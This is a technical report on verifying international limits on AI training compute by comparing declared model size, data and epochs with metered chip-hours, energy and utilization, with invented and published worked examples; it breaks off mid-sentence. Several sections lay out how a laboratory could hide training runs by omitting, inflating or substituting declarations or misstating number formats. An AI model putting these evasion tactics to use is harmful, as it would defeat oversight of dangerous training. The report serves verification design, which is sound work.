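# Reconciling declared dataset size and model size with measured compute and energy use

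## What is declared, what is measured, and why the difference matters

Compute accounting is a way to check whether the owner of a large stock of AI chips has reported everything the chips did. An outside inspector estimates how much computation the reported projects should have taken and compares that estimate with measurements of how long the chips ran and how much electricity they drew. If the chips did far more computation than the reported projects should have taken, the reports are probably incomplete. The method is mainly useful for international agreements to limit the training of powerful AI systems, because rival governments are unlikely to trust each other's reports of what happens inside a data centre.

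No such agreement is in force, but several groups have drafted one. One full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt progress toward superhuman AI. It limits the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. It would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring and prior approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft keeps these numbers. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would already cover models of that size. The limits are based on training compute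 because it does much to determine what a model can do, a premise of *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how to build a "pause button" for large training runs.

Drafts like this tend to allow narrow scientific uses of AI. The MIRI text lets the agreement's technical body exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other uses it considers safe, and an exempt project could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. PauseAI, which campaigns for a global pause, excludes narrow systems from its proposal, such as image recognition for cancer diagnosis. A model that predicts protein properties would be a natural candidate for exemption.

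A laboratory permitted under the exemption to train a protein model has a lawful reason to own thousands of AI chips and run them day and night, but the same chips can train a general-purpose language model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) makes the broader point that harmful and beneficial models are trained on the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. An inspector walking through the hall would therefore see the same equipment in both cases.

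### The parties, the quantities and an example

In this report, the operator is the party that runs the chips and declares what they do. The verifier is an outside party that checks the declaration and does not trust the operator. Shavit and many later writers call the operator the "Prover", a term from computer security. Shavit assumes that the operator might gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. That assumption fits the exempt laboratory well, since an operator that cheated openly would lose the exemption.

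In this example, a laboratory declares that it has trained a protein model, and the verifier has meters on the laboratory's chips. The case and its figures are invented.

| Quantity | Illustrative value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 20 billion parameters | Operator's declaration |
| Training data | 1 trillion tokens | Operator's declaration |
| Passes over the data | 4 epochs | Operator's declaration |
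| Chip time | 2 million active hours on NVIDIA A100 chips | Verifier's meters |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and training adjusts them. A token, or sample, is one unit of training data, usually a piece of a word in a language model and one amino acid in this protein model. An epoch is one full pass over the dataset, so with four epochs the model processes 4 trillion tokens. The verifier can use the declared parameter count, dataset size and number of epochs to estimate how many operations the training needed. The usual estimate gives about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which falls between the two MIRI thresholds, so the run is legal only with approval.

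A chip-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. Some records count the hours for which a user reserved a chip, even if it sat idle. The 2 million hours in the example are active hours, when the meters showed the chip at work. Running without a break, 2,000 chips would log about that many in six weeks. Counting active hours is fairly easy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests putting electricity meters on the unit that distributes power to each server, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging so that nobody can bypass them. But the number of operations in a chip-hour depends on how hard the chip worked. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number formats common in training, and real training reaches only a fraction of that, called the utilization.

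A meter can also record energy. Every operation uses some electricity, so the total drawn limits the total work done. The limit is loose because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls.

NVIDIA's H100, which is newer than the A100, has a peak rate of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the same 2 million hours on H100s could allow about three times as much work. The example uses the A100 because Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the energy cost of its operations in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, where they asked how much work an operator could hide behind a given power reading. They checked their results on further A100s and found agreement to within 2 to 3 per cent, which gives some reason to apply the figures to a hall full of A100s. Their formulas also apply to other chips,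 but they note that their numbers do not.

### The balance

The comparison comes down to a sum. All the computation that the meters recorded must belong to the final training run that the operator declared, or to the development work that the operator declared, or to something the operator has not explained:

$$C_{\text{measured}} = C_{\text{final run}} + C_{\text{development}} + C_{\text{unexplained}}$$

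The left side comes from the verifier's meters, while the operator reports the final run and the development work. Development covers everything a laboratory does on the way to its final model, including small trial runs to compare settings (a hyperparameter sweep), runs that crash, and tests of new code. Being preliminary does not exempt this work from the rules, and the MIRI draft includes large hyperparameter searches in its definition of a training run.

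Nobody reports or meters unexplained compute, so the verifier calculates it by subtraction, and the result includes the errors in all the other terms. Overestimating the development work makes unexplained compute look smaller than it is, and a meter that reads high makes it look larger.

There is also a problem of units. The meters give hours and joules, while the declaration leads to a number of operations, and the verifier has to convert one into the other before subtracting anything. Baker and colleagues describe conversions in both directions. The verifier can divide the declared operations by the rate at which the chips could realistically deliver them, which gives the hours the declared work should have taken. Or it can start from the power reading and estimate how many operations the chips executed. In chip-hours, the example becomes

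$$2{,}000{,}000 = H_{\text{final run}} + H_{\text{development}} + H_{\text{unexplained}}$$

and a lot now depends on how efficient the verifier assumes the laboratory was. If it assumes slow, wasteful training, the protein model uses up more of the 2 million hours and little is left over. If it assumes efficient training, the protein model needs fewer hours and the remainder grows. Baker and colleagues recommend the efficient assumption, since otherwise a laboratory could run its declared work faster than expected and keep the spare hours for itself. The price is that an honest laboratory with mediocre engineers may be unable to account for its own chips.

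The gap between declared and measured compute does not have to be zero, and in practice it won't be. Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a more modest aim in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms that the register is correct, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left unaccounted for to allow a violation, such as training a forbidden model.

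The remainder can also be negative, if the declared work would need more hours than the meters recorded. In that case, either the operator has overstated its work or the verifier has misjudged the chips.

### Three ways to make a false declaration

The simplest way for a laboratory to lie is to leave a project out of its report. Suppose the laboratory trains its protein model as declared but also uses the same chips, at other times, for a language model it doesn't report. The meters still count those hours, which end up in the unexplained term because they belong to no declared project. The balance can reveal this kind of omission as long as the hidden run is large compared with the uncertainty in the other terms. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to uses of thousands of chips over several months, partly because smaller violations are hard to tell from statistical noise. The invented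 laboratory, with its 2 million hours, is near the bottom of that range.

A more careful operator would overstate the declared work to hide other work. Suppose the protein model went through its data twice, but the laboratory declares four epochs. The declared final run is then twice as large as the real one, and the laboratory can use the hours that the extra two epochs would have taken for the language model. Padding the development work is even easier, because nobody outside the laboratory knows how many trial runs such a project needs. Baker and colleagues list several tricks of this kind. The operator can claim that it ran the same workload, or nearly the same one, more often than it did. It can also submit code with computations that don't affect the result, then skip them when the program runs. Baker and colleagues think the padded code would be the hardest of these tricks to counter.

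Inflated declarations weaken the balance but don't make it useless. An operator must assign every hour it claims as cover for hidden computing to a specific declared run with its own settings and results, and the verifier can ask to see any of them. To hide a big run, the operator needs many such entries or a few very large ones.

The third lie is substitution, which the balance does not help detect. The laboratory trains a language model with 20 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of text, for four epochs, instead of the declared protein model. The operation count and chip-hours are about the same, and the energy reading may not reveal the switch either. The remainder is no larger than an honest laboratory's, because the undeclared run replaces the declared one in the sum.

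Kimpson and colleagues assume that the declared computation really ran, and they state that a power meter cannot confirm it. Confirming it takes other methods, such as re-execution, in which the verifier repeats a sample of the declared work on hardware it trusts. Accounting gives those methods some indirect help. Baker and colleagues point out that fabricating convincing records of a training run may itself take computation, and an operator who has to account for its chip-hours has fewer available for forgery.

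### The chips have to be found first

Baker and colleagues place these problems in a wider scheme. They divide the verifier's task into declared and undeclared uses of large-scale computing, and split each of the two again:

- **1.A:** The declared uses took place as declared.
- **1.B:** The declared uses follow the rules. An honest report can still describe something forbidden, such as training on prohibited biological sequences.
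- **2.A:** Known data centres have no large undeclared uses.
- **2.B:** There are no hidden data centres or hidden collections of chips.

Omission is a failure of 2.A, and compute accounting is a method for catching it. Inflation and substitution are failures of 1.A. The two checks are connected because compute accounting subtracts declared work from measured work, and the result means little if the verifier has no independent grounds for believing the declaration.

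The balance cannot detect a hidden data centre, because it covers only a known set of chips with meters attached. If the laboratory owns a second, unregistered hall, it can train the language model there, and the declared and measured figures for the first hall will still match. Equipment can also be hidden inside a known site, so Baker and colleagues want inspectors to look for concealed power cables and unmetered backup generators.

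Finding the chips is therefore an earlier step. Shavit proposes monitoring the supply chain so that inspectors know how many chips each operator has. Scher and Thiergart also treat finding chips as a separate goal, and would rather track them from the factory than search for secret buildings. This may well be the harder half of the problem. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposed agreements and examined how each kind of control would fare as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls. They expect monitoring of known facilities to remain effective, because inspectors watch each chip individually and can cut the power as a last resort. They expect the search for hidden capacity to fail, because a small data centre looks much like a great many other buildings. By their account, satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100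 chips) but may miss smaller ones, and a hall with 2,000 A100s would be far below that threshold.

An operator who wants to cheat will look for the weakest of the four checks, and Baker and colleagues conclude that the overall chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that the weakest check catches it. If every registered chip has a good meter, the weakest point may be detecting chips in an unregistered warehouse.

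## The work implied by model size, data and epochs

To fill in the final-run term of the balance, the verifier turns the operator's declaration into a number of operations. For a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models and many protein models, a short formula is usually enough:

$$C = 6ND$$

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend the formula for most cases in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study they wrote for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre to help apply the EU AI Act. The Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. One advantage they see is that anyone who knows the plan for a run can calculate its compute before the run starts. A verifier could approve the protein model at a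 stated size and later compare the meter readings with the compute calculated from the plan.

### Where the six comes from

A neural network processes its input through a series of layers, and nearly all the work in a layer is matrix multiplication. The layer receives each token as a list of numbers, multiplies these numbers by its parameters and adds up the products. Each parameter therefore accounts for one multiplication and one addition per token, so a full pass from input to output (the forward pass) through a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token.

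Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error. In this pass, every layer does two matrix multiplications. One calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters, which training uses to adjust them. The other calculates how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which the previous layer needs for its own calculation. Each is as large as the multiplication in the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4N. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, estimated compute this way, and *CWM* (2025), on a language model for code, derives the same figure layer by layer.

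Training takes about six floating-point operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Updating the parameters takes further arithmetic, but this happens only once per batch of many thousands of tokens, so it adds almost nothing to the total.

D counts every token each time the model processes it, so for the invented laboratory it is 4 trillion, and

$$C = 6 \times (2 \times 10^{10}) \times (4 \times 10^{12}) = 4.8 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

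Multiplying the tokens in each training step by the number of steps also gives D, and *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses this method. The verifier should ask for both sets of figures, because an operator who falsely claims two extra epochs must also invent the steps for them, and training logs normally record every step.

### Corrections for transformers

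**Attention.** In a transformer, each token draws on the other tokens in its sequence through an operation called attention. Attention multiplies tokens by one another as well as by parameters, and 6ND leaves out the token-by-token part. *CWM* gives the missing term. If S is the sequence length, d the width of the model (how many numbers represent a token) and L the number of layers, the total becomes

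$$C = (6N + 12SdL)\,D$$

The factor of 12 drops to 6 in models where each token attends only to the tokens before it, as in most chatbots. In protein models, each amino acid can often attend to the whole chain, so the factor stays at 12.

Suppose the 20-billion-parameter model has 64 layers and a width of 5,120. With chains of 512 amino acids, attention adds about 1.7 per cent to the total compute. With sequences of 8,192, it adds 27 per cent, or 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is more than the compute for a whole epoch. The verifier therefore needs the distribution of sequence lengths rather than a simple average, because a longer sequence contains more tokens and each token takes more compute. It should also ask whether the laboratory packs several proteins into one long sequence. If so, well-written code skips attention between unrelated proteins, and the lengths of the individual proteins determine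 the attention compute.

For ordinary language models, the correction for attention is small. The GPT-3 paper left attention out because it usually made up less than 10 per cent of the work. Erben and colleagues tested the simple formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained mostly on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5 per cent of training on sequences of 131,000. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 per cent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

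**Inactive parameters.** A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Erben and colleagues therefore count only the active parameters. If only 4 billion of the laboratory's 20 billion parameters are active for any token, the true work is 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP. An operator who falsely declares the model as an ordinary dense one could hide another 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The GPT-3 paper similarly counts only half the parameters of T5, an older Google language model, because each token passes through either its encoder or its decoder.

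**Frozen parameters.** Laboratories often train only part of an existing model and leave the other parameters frozen. Erben and colleagues count four operations per token for each frozen parameter instead of six, since training no longer has to compute how to change it. This is right when the frozen layers sit between the output and a layer still being trained, because the error signal has to pass back through them. If the frozen layers all come first, the backward pass can stop before it reaches them, and each of their parameters needs only two operations per token.

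*Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* describes models in which only the last hidden layer and the output head are trained. These hold about 2.8 per cent of the parameters in the 3-billion-parameter version, so training it takes about 2.1 operations per parameter per token. The JRC rule would give about 4.1, and 6ND would overstate the work almost threefold.

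Many protein models learn by predicting masked (hidden) amino acids. Training scores only the predictions at the masked positions, but the network usually processes the entire chain, so D includes all of it. Some designs remove the masked tokens before they reach the main network, in which case D includes only the remaining tokens.

**Low precision.** A 16-bit and an 8-bit operation each count as one FLOP. Erben and colleagues make an exception for BitNet, which has one-bit parameters, and suggest that the factor of six might fall as low as 0.16. But they get this number by dividing six by a ratio of energies, and BitNet still performs the additions. The figure might help estimate energy use, but a verifier who used it to count operations would get a total that is far too low.

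### Data that other models produce

A laboratory can train a model on text or protein structures that another model generated, or have a larger "teacher" model guide the training. In both cases, 6ND omits the other model's compute. Erben and colleagues recommend excluding the generation of reusable synthetic data, and the training of the models that generate it, from a model's official compute total. They concede that a recital of the AI Act suggests the opposite. Whatever the legal answer, the balance has to include this compute if it ran on the metered chips, because the meters recorded it.

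A teacher that is not being trained does only forward passes, so its compute is easy to estimate. A 20-billion-parameter teacher that generates the laboratory's dataset of 1 trillion tokens once needs about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 8 per cent of the declared run. If the teacher instead scores every token in all four epochs, it needs 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the declared run. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by producing answers and receiving scores for them, can involve several such supporting models. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) calculates compute separately for a reward model, which scores a whole answer, and a critic, which gives a value at every token.

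The implied compute is often trivial. In an example from Erben and colleagues, developers tuned a 405-billion-parameter model to human preferences with 150 million tokens. Training plus the reference model's forward passes took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10^25 for the original training. A declaration that assigns a large share of the chip-hours to teacher models should therefore come with a correspondingly large dataset, which the verifier can ask to see.

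### Why parameters predict scientific models badly

The rule 6ND works when each parameter is used once per token. Many scientific models don't meet that condition. A convolutional network applies the same small grid of parameters at every position in an image. In a layer that covers 256 by 256 pixels, each parameter is used 65,536 times per image, so if the operator declares images as its samples, 6ND underestimates the layer's compute by that factor. A graph network, which some weather models use to represent the atmosphere, applies the same parameters to every connection in the graph and may repeat this for many rounds.

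A more general formula handles these cases. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) multiplies the operations in one forward and one backward pass by the number of passes in training. Since the backward pass costs about twice the forward pass,

$$C = 3 \times F \times P$$

where F is the work of a forward pass on one sample and P is the number of samples the model processes over all epochs. For a plain transformer F is 2N per token, which gives 6ND again. For anything else, somebody has to work out F.

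Ball, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *TESSERA v2*, did this for a model that summarises satellite observations. One of their samples is a year of readings for a single 10-metre square of land. In training, the encoder handles 12 observations per sample on average, and it runs three times on each sample because the method compares different views of the same square. The main term of their formula is therefore

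$$18 \times D \times N_{\text{encoder}} \times 12$$

with 18 in place of six to account for the three runs. Smaller terms cover parts of the network that act once per sample. Their largest model has 2 billion parameters and saw about 14 billion samples once. If the operator of such a model declared only those two numbers, 6ND would give 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP. With nearly all the parameters in the encoder, the real figure is about 6 × 10^21, or 36 times as much. Calling an observation a token, as opposed to the whole year, removes a factor of 12, and the three runs account for the rest.

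### AlphaFold2, a worked case

Much larger errors occur with AlphaFold2, DeepMind's model for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids (residues). AlphaFold2 keeps a list of numbers for every pair of residues. A stretch of 256 residues has 65,536 pairs, so a parameter that acts on pairs requires 256 times as much computation per residue as one in a plain transformer. The model also processes an alignment of related proteins, which adds rows of data for the same parameters to process.

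The operation that takes the most compute updates each pair of residues using triangles of residues. As *TurboPairFormer* (2026) explains, this triangular attention consists of one ordinary attention operation per residue, each requiring compute that grows with the square of the sequence length. The total compute therefore grows with the cube of the length, so doubling the length multiplies it by eight.

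In *SimpleFold*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects the total operation count. They built a protein-folding model from standard transformer blocks, without pair representations or triangle updates, and used a software profiler to count the operations in one forward pass at 256 residues. The table compares their counts with 2ND, the simple rule's estimate for a forward pass (1 GFLOP is a billion operations).

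| Model | Parameters | 2ND estimate | Counted work | Counted ÷ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 | 95 million | 49 GFLOP | 30,935 GFLOP | 636 |
| ESMFold | 710 million | 364 GFLOP | 3,400 GFLOP | 9.4 |
| SimpleFold-100M | 94 million | 48 GFLOP | 66.5 GFLOP | 1.4 |
| SimpleFold-3B | 2.86 billion | 1,464 GFLOP | 1,382 GFLOP | 0.94 |

AlphaFold2 and the smallest SimpleFold model have almost the same number of parameters, but AlphaFold2 requires about 465 times as much computation. Wang and colleagues state the number of residues and atoms used for their counts but not the alignment depth or the number of repeated passes, both of which affect AlphaFold2's total. The factor of 636 is therefore specific to their setup. A different setup could change it severalfold, but 6ND would still be useless for this model.

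By the 6ND rule, training an AlphaFold2-type model on 10 million protein segments of 256 residues takes 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP. Counting the operations in the forward pass and multiplying by three gives 9.3 × 10^20 FLOP. A verifier who relied on 6ND would therefore wrongly conclude that a laboratory that had declared this run accurately was hiding more than 99 per cent of its compute.

Segment length also changes during training. *FastFold* (2022) gives 256 residues for AlphaFold's initial training and 384 for fine-tuning. Each longer segment requires about 3.4 times as much computation for triangular attention, so the operator has to declare the number of samples at each length.

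An operator could exploit this to a limited extent by claiming a compute-intensive design. If the invented laboratory said that its 20-billion-parameter model worked like AlphaFold2, the declared work would rise from 4.8 × 10^23 to about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. That claim would fail because the 2 million metered A100 hours allow at most 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, even at the chips' peak rate. A claim that some pair layers doubled the work would fit within that limit and double the compute that the declaration could account for.

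Memory also limits the sequence length that can be plausibly declared, because training at that length has to fit on the declared chips. *MegaFold* (2025) reports that in AlphaFold3, the intermediate results of the main attention operation grew from 3.75 to 24.61 gigabytes when the sequence length doubled from 96 to 192. Operators can save memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, which increases the number of operations executed but not the declared work.

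### Repeated passes and diffusion

AlphaFold2 also feeds its output back in as input several times, a procedure called recycling. If a training program runs four forward passes and calculates the backward pass only for the last, each sample takes the compute of six forward passes, twice the normal three. If it calculates the backward pass for all four, each sample takes the compute of twelve. The operator therefore has to declare both the number of forward passes and how many of them have a backward pass.

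Diffusion models, and the closely related flow-matching models such as SimpleFold, learn to turn random noise into a structure. A training step normally takes one example, adds a random amount of noise and makes a single forward and backward pass. Wang and colleagues put 24 copies of each protein, with different amounts of noise, through their largest model. By the usual definition, one epoch is one pass over its 8.7 million training structures, which at the full length of 256 residues takes about 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP if each structure counts once and 8.7 × 10^20 if all 24 copies count.

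SimpleFold also used compute in two places that a short declaration could miss. A frozen 3-billion-parameter language model first converts the amino acids into numbers. Running this model once per protein and reusing the result for all 24 copies adds 1 or 2 per cent to the training work, but running it again for each copy adds 37 per cent. After the main training, Wang and colleagues also trained a small module to estimate the model's confidence, which required the frozen folding model to generate complete structures. Each structure took 200 steps, with one forward pass per step, which is as much work as 67 ordinary training steps on one example with a network of the same size.

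Most of the training structures were predictions by other models, which the team took from public databases. Producing 8.6 million of them with a single AlphaFold2 pass each, at 256 residues, would take about 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP. Wang and colleagues did not have to run this computation, and an operator who uses the same databases cannot cite it to explain excess compute use.

### Counting operations from tensor shapes

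A program called a FLOP counter can count the operations, so nobody has to derive these formulas by hand. Neural networks store their data in tensors, which are arrays of numbers with a fixed shape. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes about 2mkn operations, whatever numbers they contain, so the counter can work from the shapes alone. It records the shapes in every matrix multiplication as the network runs and adds up the operations. PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, includes a FLOP counter, and Wang and colleagues used a similar tool from the DeepSpeed library.

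Ball and colleagues checked their satellite formula against PyTorch's counter over a range of model sizes, sequence lengths and batch sizes, and the two agreed to within 2 per cent. When they left out the part of the network that merges radar and optical data, the formula fell 1.3 to 2.6 per cent short. This is good evidence that a careful formula captures the work of an unusual design, but not that an operator ran the code it submitted.

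A verifier often needs to run a counter on only one training step, because later steps have the same shapes. The count doesn't require the trained parameters or the real data. Some software can propagate the shapes through the network without doing the arithmetic, so the verifier could count the operations of a very large model on an ordinary computer. When the shapes depend on the data, as with proteins of different lengths or graphs of different sizes, the verifier needs a representative set of batches.

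Counters can miss operations too. Engineers often replace standard operations with custom code for speed, as with the fast triangular attention in *TurboPairFormer*, and a counter may record nothing for a custom operation until someone supplies its formula. Counters also tend to ignore small operations that take noticeable time. In AlphaFold, according to *ScaleFold* (2024), each training step launches more than 150,000 separate operations, and layer normalization, a rescaling step with little arithmetic, takes 14 per cent of the training time. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) includes such operations in its formula but leaves out recomputation, and calls the result "algorithmic FLOPs". An agreement would have to fix one convention so that operator and verifier count the same things.

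A counter includes pointless operations in its total, so the padded code that Baker and colleagues worry about gets a higher count. The verifier has to read the code to notice the padding.

Erben and colleagues would have developers write out a formula for each phase of training and link it to their documentation, including diagrams of how data flows through the system. The details a verifier needs depend on the design:

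| Design | What the operator has to disclose |
|---|---|
| Plain transformer | Parameters, layers, width, tokens per step, number of steps, sequence lengths |
| Mixture of experts | Parameters active per token, with the routing rule |
| Partly frozen model | Which layers are frozen, where they sit, whether the program stores and reuses their output |
| Convolution or graph network | Input size at each layer, or the number of connections and rounds |
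| Pair-based protein model | Samples at each segment length, alignment depth, repeated passes and which of them run backward |
| Diffusion or flow matching | Noised copies per example, any complete generation during training |
| Teachers and synthetic data | Teacher's size, amount of data generated, which chips did the work |

The parameter-based method requires details of the architecture and dataset, many of which developers may consider sensitive. Erben and colleagues list this requirement as a weakness of the method, and they prefer hardware measurements as the main basis for regulation.

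### A test on published figures

To be useful, declared parameter and token counts should reproduce the compute that developers of scientific models report. For the chemical language models mentioned earlier, the match is trivial because the researchers state that they calculated compute as 6ND instead of using measured chip time. Repeating that calculation would only check their arithmetic.

ESM3 is a more useful test. It is a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, which in 2024 believed that no biological model had ever used more compute. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024), the paper on the model, gives 98 billion parameters, 771 billion unique tokens and 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. The simple rule yields

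$$6 \times (9.8 \times 10^{10}) \times (7.71 \times 10^{11}) = 4.5 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The reported compute is 2.4 times what the model size and unique token count imply for a single pass through the data. The model may have seen much of its data more than once, since the declared dataset size counts only unique tokens. Training on about 1.8 trillion tokens in total, including repeats, would account for the difference. Attention or other parts of the network could also explain some of it, and the headline figures are not enough to determine how much each contributes.

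The gap is 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the invented laboratory's entire declared run. ESM3 would also fall just above the 10^24 limit in the MIRI draft and would need an exemption. EvolutionaryScale's website rounds the total to 10^24. This is harmless in an advertisement, but the 7 × 10^22 FLOP lost in rounding would be enough for a separate training run that needed its own approval under the draft.

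## Chip-hours and hardware utilization

A verifier can also estimate compute from the hardware, without knowing anything about the model. The estimate multiplies four numbers:

$$C = n \times t \times R \times U$$

Here n is the number of chips, t is the time each chip ran in seconds, R is the peak rate in operations per second, and U is the utilization, the fraction of the peak rate that the chips reached on average. In the invented example, the meters already give chips multiplied by time. Two million hours on A100s, at 312 trillion operations a second, come to

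$$2{,}000{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times (3.12 \times 10^{14}) = 2.25 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The chips' capacity is the most 16-bit arithmetic they could have done in the metered time. The laboratory declared 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 21 per cent of that capacity. Either the chips averaged about a fifth of their peak rate, or they ran faster and also did work not included in the declared figure.

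The first three numbers are fairly easy to establish. The meters give the hours, and the chipmaker publishes the peak rate. Baker and colleagues note that a chipmaker might collude with an operator from the same country, so the verifier may want to compare the chips with known reference chips or scan their circuits layer by layer. Utilization is much harder to establish, because it can range from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent depending on the workload, the hardware and the skill of the engineers. Baker and colleagues see no simple way to deduce it from outside. For language-model training, Erben and colleagues put it usually at 20 to 60 per cent.

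Monitoring software often displays a "GPU utilization" percentage, but this is only the share of time the chip was running some program. A chip can show 100 per cent while it mostly waits for data.

### Model utilization and hardware utilization

Engineers measure utilization in two ways, both of which divide a count of operations by the number the chip could have executed at its peak rate. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) counts only the operations the training algorithm requires, while hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts every operation the chip executed, including repeated ones.

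For a plain transformer, MFU follows from the training speed. By the 6ND rule, a model with N parameters needs 6N operations per token, so

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{6N \times \text{tokens per second per chip}}{R}$$

The protein model processed 4 trillion tokens in 7.2 billion chip-seconds, or about 556 tokens per second on each chip. For a model with 20 billion parameters, that rate requires 6.7 × 10^13 operations per second on each chip, which again gives a utilization of 21 per cent.

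HFU is higher than MFU mainly because of recomputation, in which a program repeats work from the forward pass to save memory. If a program repeats the entire forward pass, it executes eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, so HFU is a third higher than MFU. A run with an MFU of 30 per cent would then have an HFU of 40 per cent. Many programs repeat only the parts of the forward pass that take less compute, which makes the difference smaller.

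Chips contain counters that record executed operations, so HFU can be measured directly. *TokenJoule* (2026) describes a model that predicts this activity from the workload. In 151 runs of language models with up to 30 billion parameters, its predictions of matrix operations and memory traffic differed from the counter readings by an average of 3.3 per cent on A100s and 6.6 per cent on H100s. An honest description of a workload therefore allows a good prediction of what the chip executes. But these were profiling tests on single steps, in which nobody had a reason to tamper with the counters, whereas a verifier who reads counters on the operator's own machines has to trust those machines.

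### Why chips run below their peak

Memory speed often limits hardware utilization. An A100 can read about 2 trillion bytes a second from its main memory, according to *TokenJoule*, and perform 312 trillion operations a second. To keep its arithmetic units busy, it has to perform about 150 operations for every byte it reads, or 300 for every 16-bit number. Multiplying large matrices meets this requirement because each number is used in many multiplications. Rescaling a layer's output takes only a few operations per number, so the arithmetic units are idle for most of that step.

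Communication between chips is slower still. On Alps, the Swiss supercomputer used for the Apertus language models, each chip has a network connection of 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) a second. After each training step, the chips must combine their calculations of how to change the parameters. For 20 billion parameters, these results take up 40 gigabytes in 16-bit format, and a chip would need 1.6 seconds to send the full set over its connection. Engineers reduce the delay by dividing the data among chips and sending it while other calculations continue, but they rarely remove it completely.

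Large models also lose time to pipeline gaps. If a model doesn't fit on one chip, engineers can place consecutive groups of layers on different chips, like stations on an assembly line. The last chip has nothing to do until the first data arrives, and the first chip later waits for results to come back. With p stages and a batch split into m equal pieces, a simple schedule leaves each chip idle for a fraction

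$$\frac{p-1}{m+p-1}$$

of the time. Eight stages and 32 pieces give 18 per cent, while eight stages and only eight pieces give 47 per cent.

Small models have low hardware utilization because their operations are too short. *TokenJoule* uses a minimum of 5 microseconds for launching and running an operation. An A100 at its peak rate could multiply two 512 by 512 matrices in under 1 microsecond. With that minimum, a program that ran such multiplications one at a time would reach at most 17 per cent of peak.

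Recomputation lowers MFU directly because the repeated operations take time but MFU doesn't count them. It can also raise MFU indirectly by freeing memory for larger batches, which use the chips more efficiently. A verifier therefore can't treat recomputation as a sign of poor engineering.

### The number format changes the peak

A chip's peak rate depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Erben and colleagues point out that an H100 can do roughly twice as many operations a second in 8-bit format as in 16-bit. They describe 16-bit as the standard in published training and 8-bit as promising. Both kinds of operation count as one FLOP, so switching to 8-bit roughly doubles the capacity of the same chip-hours and halves the utilization that a given declaration implies.

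An operator can hide computation by declaring the wrong number format. Suppose the laboratory had H100s and declared 16-bit training. At 40 per cent utilization, a verifier would allow about 337,000 chip-hours for the protein model. If the laboratory in fact trained in 8-bit format, which has twice the peak speed, and still reached 40 per cent utilization, it needed only half of those hours. It could spend the other half on a second run of the same size, and the declared and measured figures would still match. In practice the gain from 8-bit training is smaller, because parts of the program stay in higher precision and memory speed doesn't rise in proportion. The A100s in the example have no 8-bit floating-point mode, so the laboratory has less room to do this.

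Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the smallest format whenever several formats are used on the same chip. This overestimates the compute, which helps both regulators and verifiers avoid missing a large model. In verification, however, it also leaves honest operators with more unexplained compute.

Chipmakers also advertise a higher peak throughput for matrices in which half the entries are zeros, arranged so that the chip can skip them. Ordinary training doesn't use this pattern, so a verifier who used the higher figure would overestimate the chip's capacity by a factor of two.

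### Is 21 per cent believable?

The laboratory's implied utilization of 21 per cent is at the bottom of the usual range for language models. An honest laboratory with a slow network and inexperienced engineers could well have trained at that rate. But a skilled laboratory could have finished the protein model in half the time and used the remaining hours to train a language model, and its implied utilization would also be 21 per cent.

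To see how much room this leaves, the verifier assumes a utilization and calculates how many hours the declared run should have taken. At 40 per cent,

$$\frac{4.8 \times 10^{23}}{(3.12 \times 10^{14}) \times 3{,}600 \times 0.4} \approx 1.07\ \text{million chip-hours}$$

This leaves 0.93 million hours, in which the chips could have done another 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP at the same utilization. That is more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The remainder changes quickly with the assumption:

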